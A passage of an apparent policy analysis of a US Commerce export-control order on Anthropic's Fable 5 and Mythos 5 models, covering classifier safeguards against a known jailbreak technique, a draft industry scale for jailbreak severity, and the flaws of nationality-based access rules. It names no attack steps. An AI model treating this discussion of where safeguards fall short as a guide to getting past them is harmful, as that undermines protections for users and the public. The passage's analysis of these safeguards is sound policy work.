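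But the new classifier was for Fable 5, so it doesn't explain why Commerce also lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, it's odd that improving them would have changed Commerce's decision. The three conditions that Sobhan lists from Lutnick's letter concern Anthropic's future conduct and set no standard for a classifier.

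The figure of over 99% also measures only how well the classifier stops one technique that its developers already knew about, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would do against a new one. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so the change can't have kept much from an attacker in this instance, though it could matter for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The change also blocked more of honest programmers' routine coding and debugging requests.

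Anthropic's other commitments were mostly about finding weaknesses early and responding when safeguards fail. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft considers how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find out about it. The first criterion is close to uplift, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would score very low on it. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute, although Anthropic has an interest in how its own failures are scored.

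The government therefore seems to have accepted refusals together with outside testing and a threat to restore the controls. It didn't say the new classifier would have been enough by itself.

### Sorting users by nationality

The documents are much clearer about the problem with restricting access by nationality. The order was meant to keep only foreigners from using Fable 5, but Anthropic didn't know which users were American, so Americans, including security teams, couldn't use it either.

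Checking each customer's passport would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people use a model indirectly, through tools their employer has connected to it. An American company could hold the account while a foreign employee or contractor typed the prompts. Anthropic would have needed every such customer to know its users' nationalities and block the foreign users.

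A nationality rule might still work with more notice. Anthropic had only hours to comply, and given several months it might have built a version of Fable 5 for verified Americans. Far fewer people would probably have used it, since each would have had to prove citizenship or permanent residence first.

Controlling access by organisation was easier. The letter of 26 June came with a list of approved organisations, whose foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, so Anthropic no longer had to sort their staff by nationality. On the same day, OpenAI said it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. This is tiered access, with the government helping to choose the top tier. It suits a model with a few hundred institutional users, but it couldn't have served the public. Fable 5 came back only when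 Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether.

Nationality would have been poor evidence of how someone intended to use the models, even if Anthropic could have verified it. The order treated a British hospital's security team as a risk but not an American criminal. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from both models for two weeks. Rozenshtein notes that such restrictions can exclude some of the people needed to fix the weakness.
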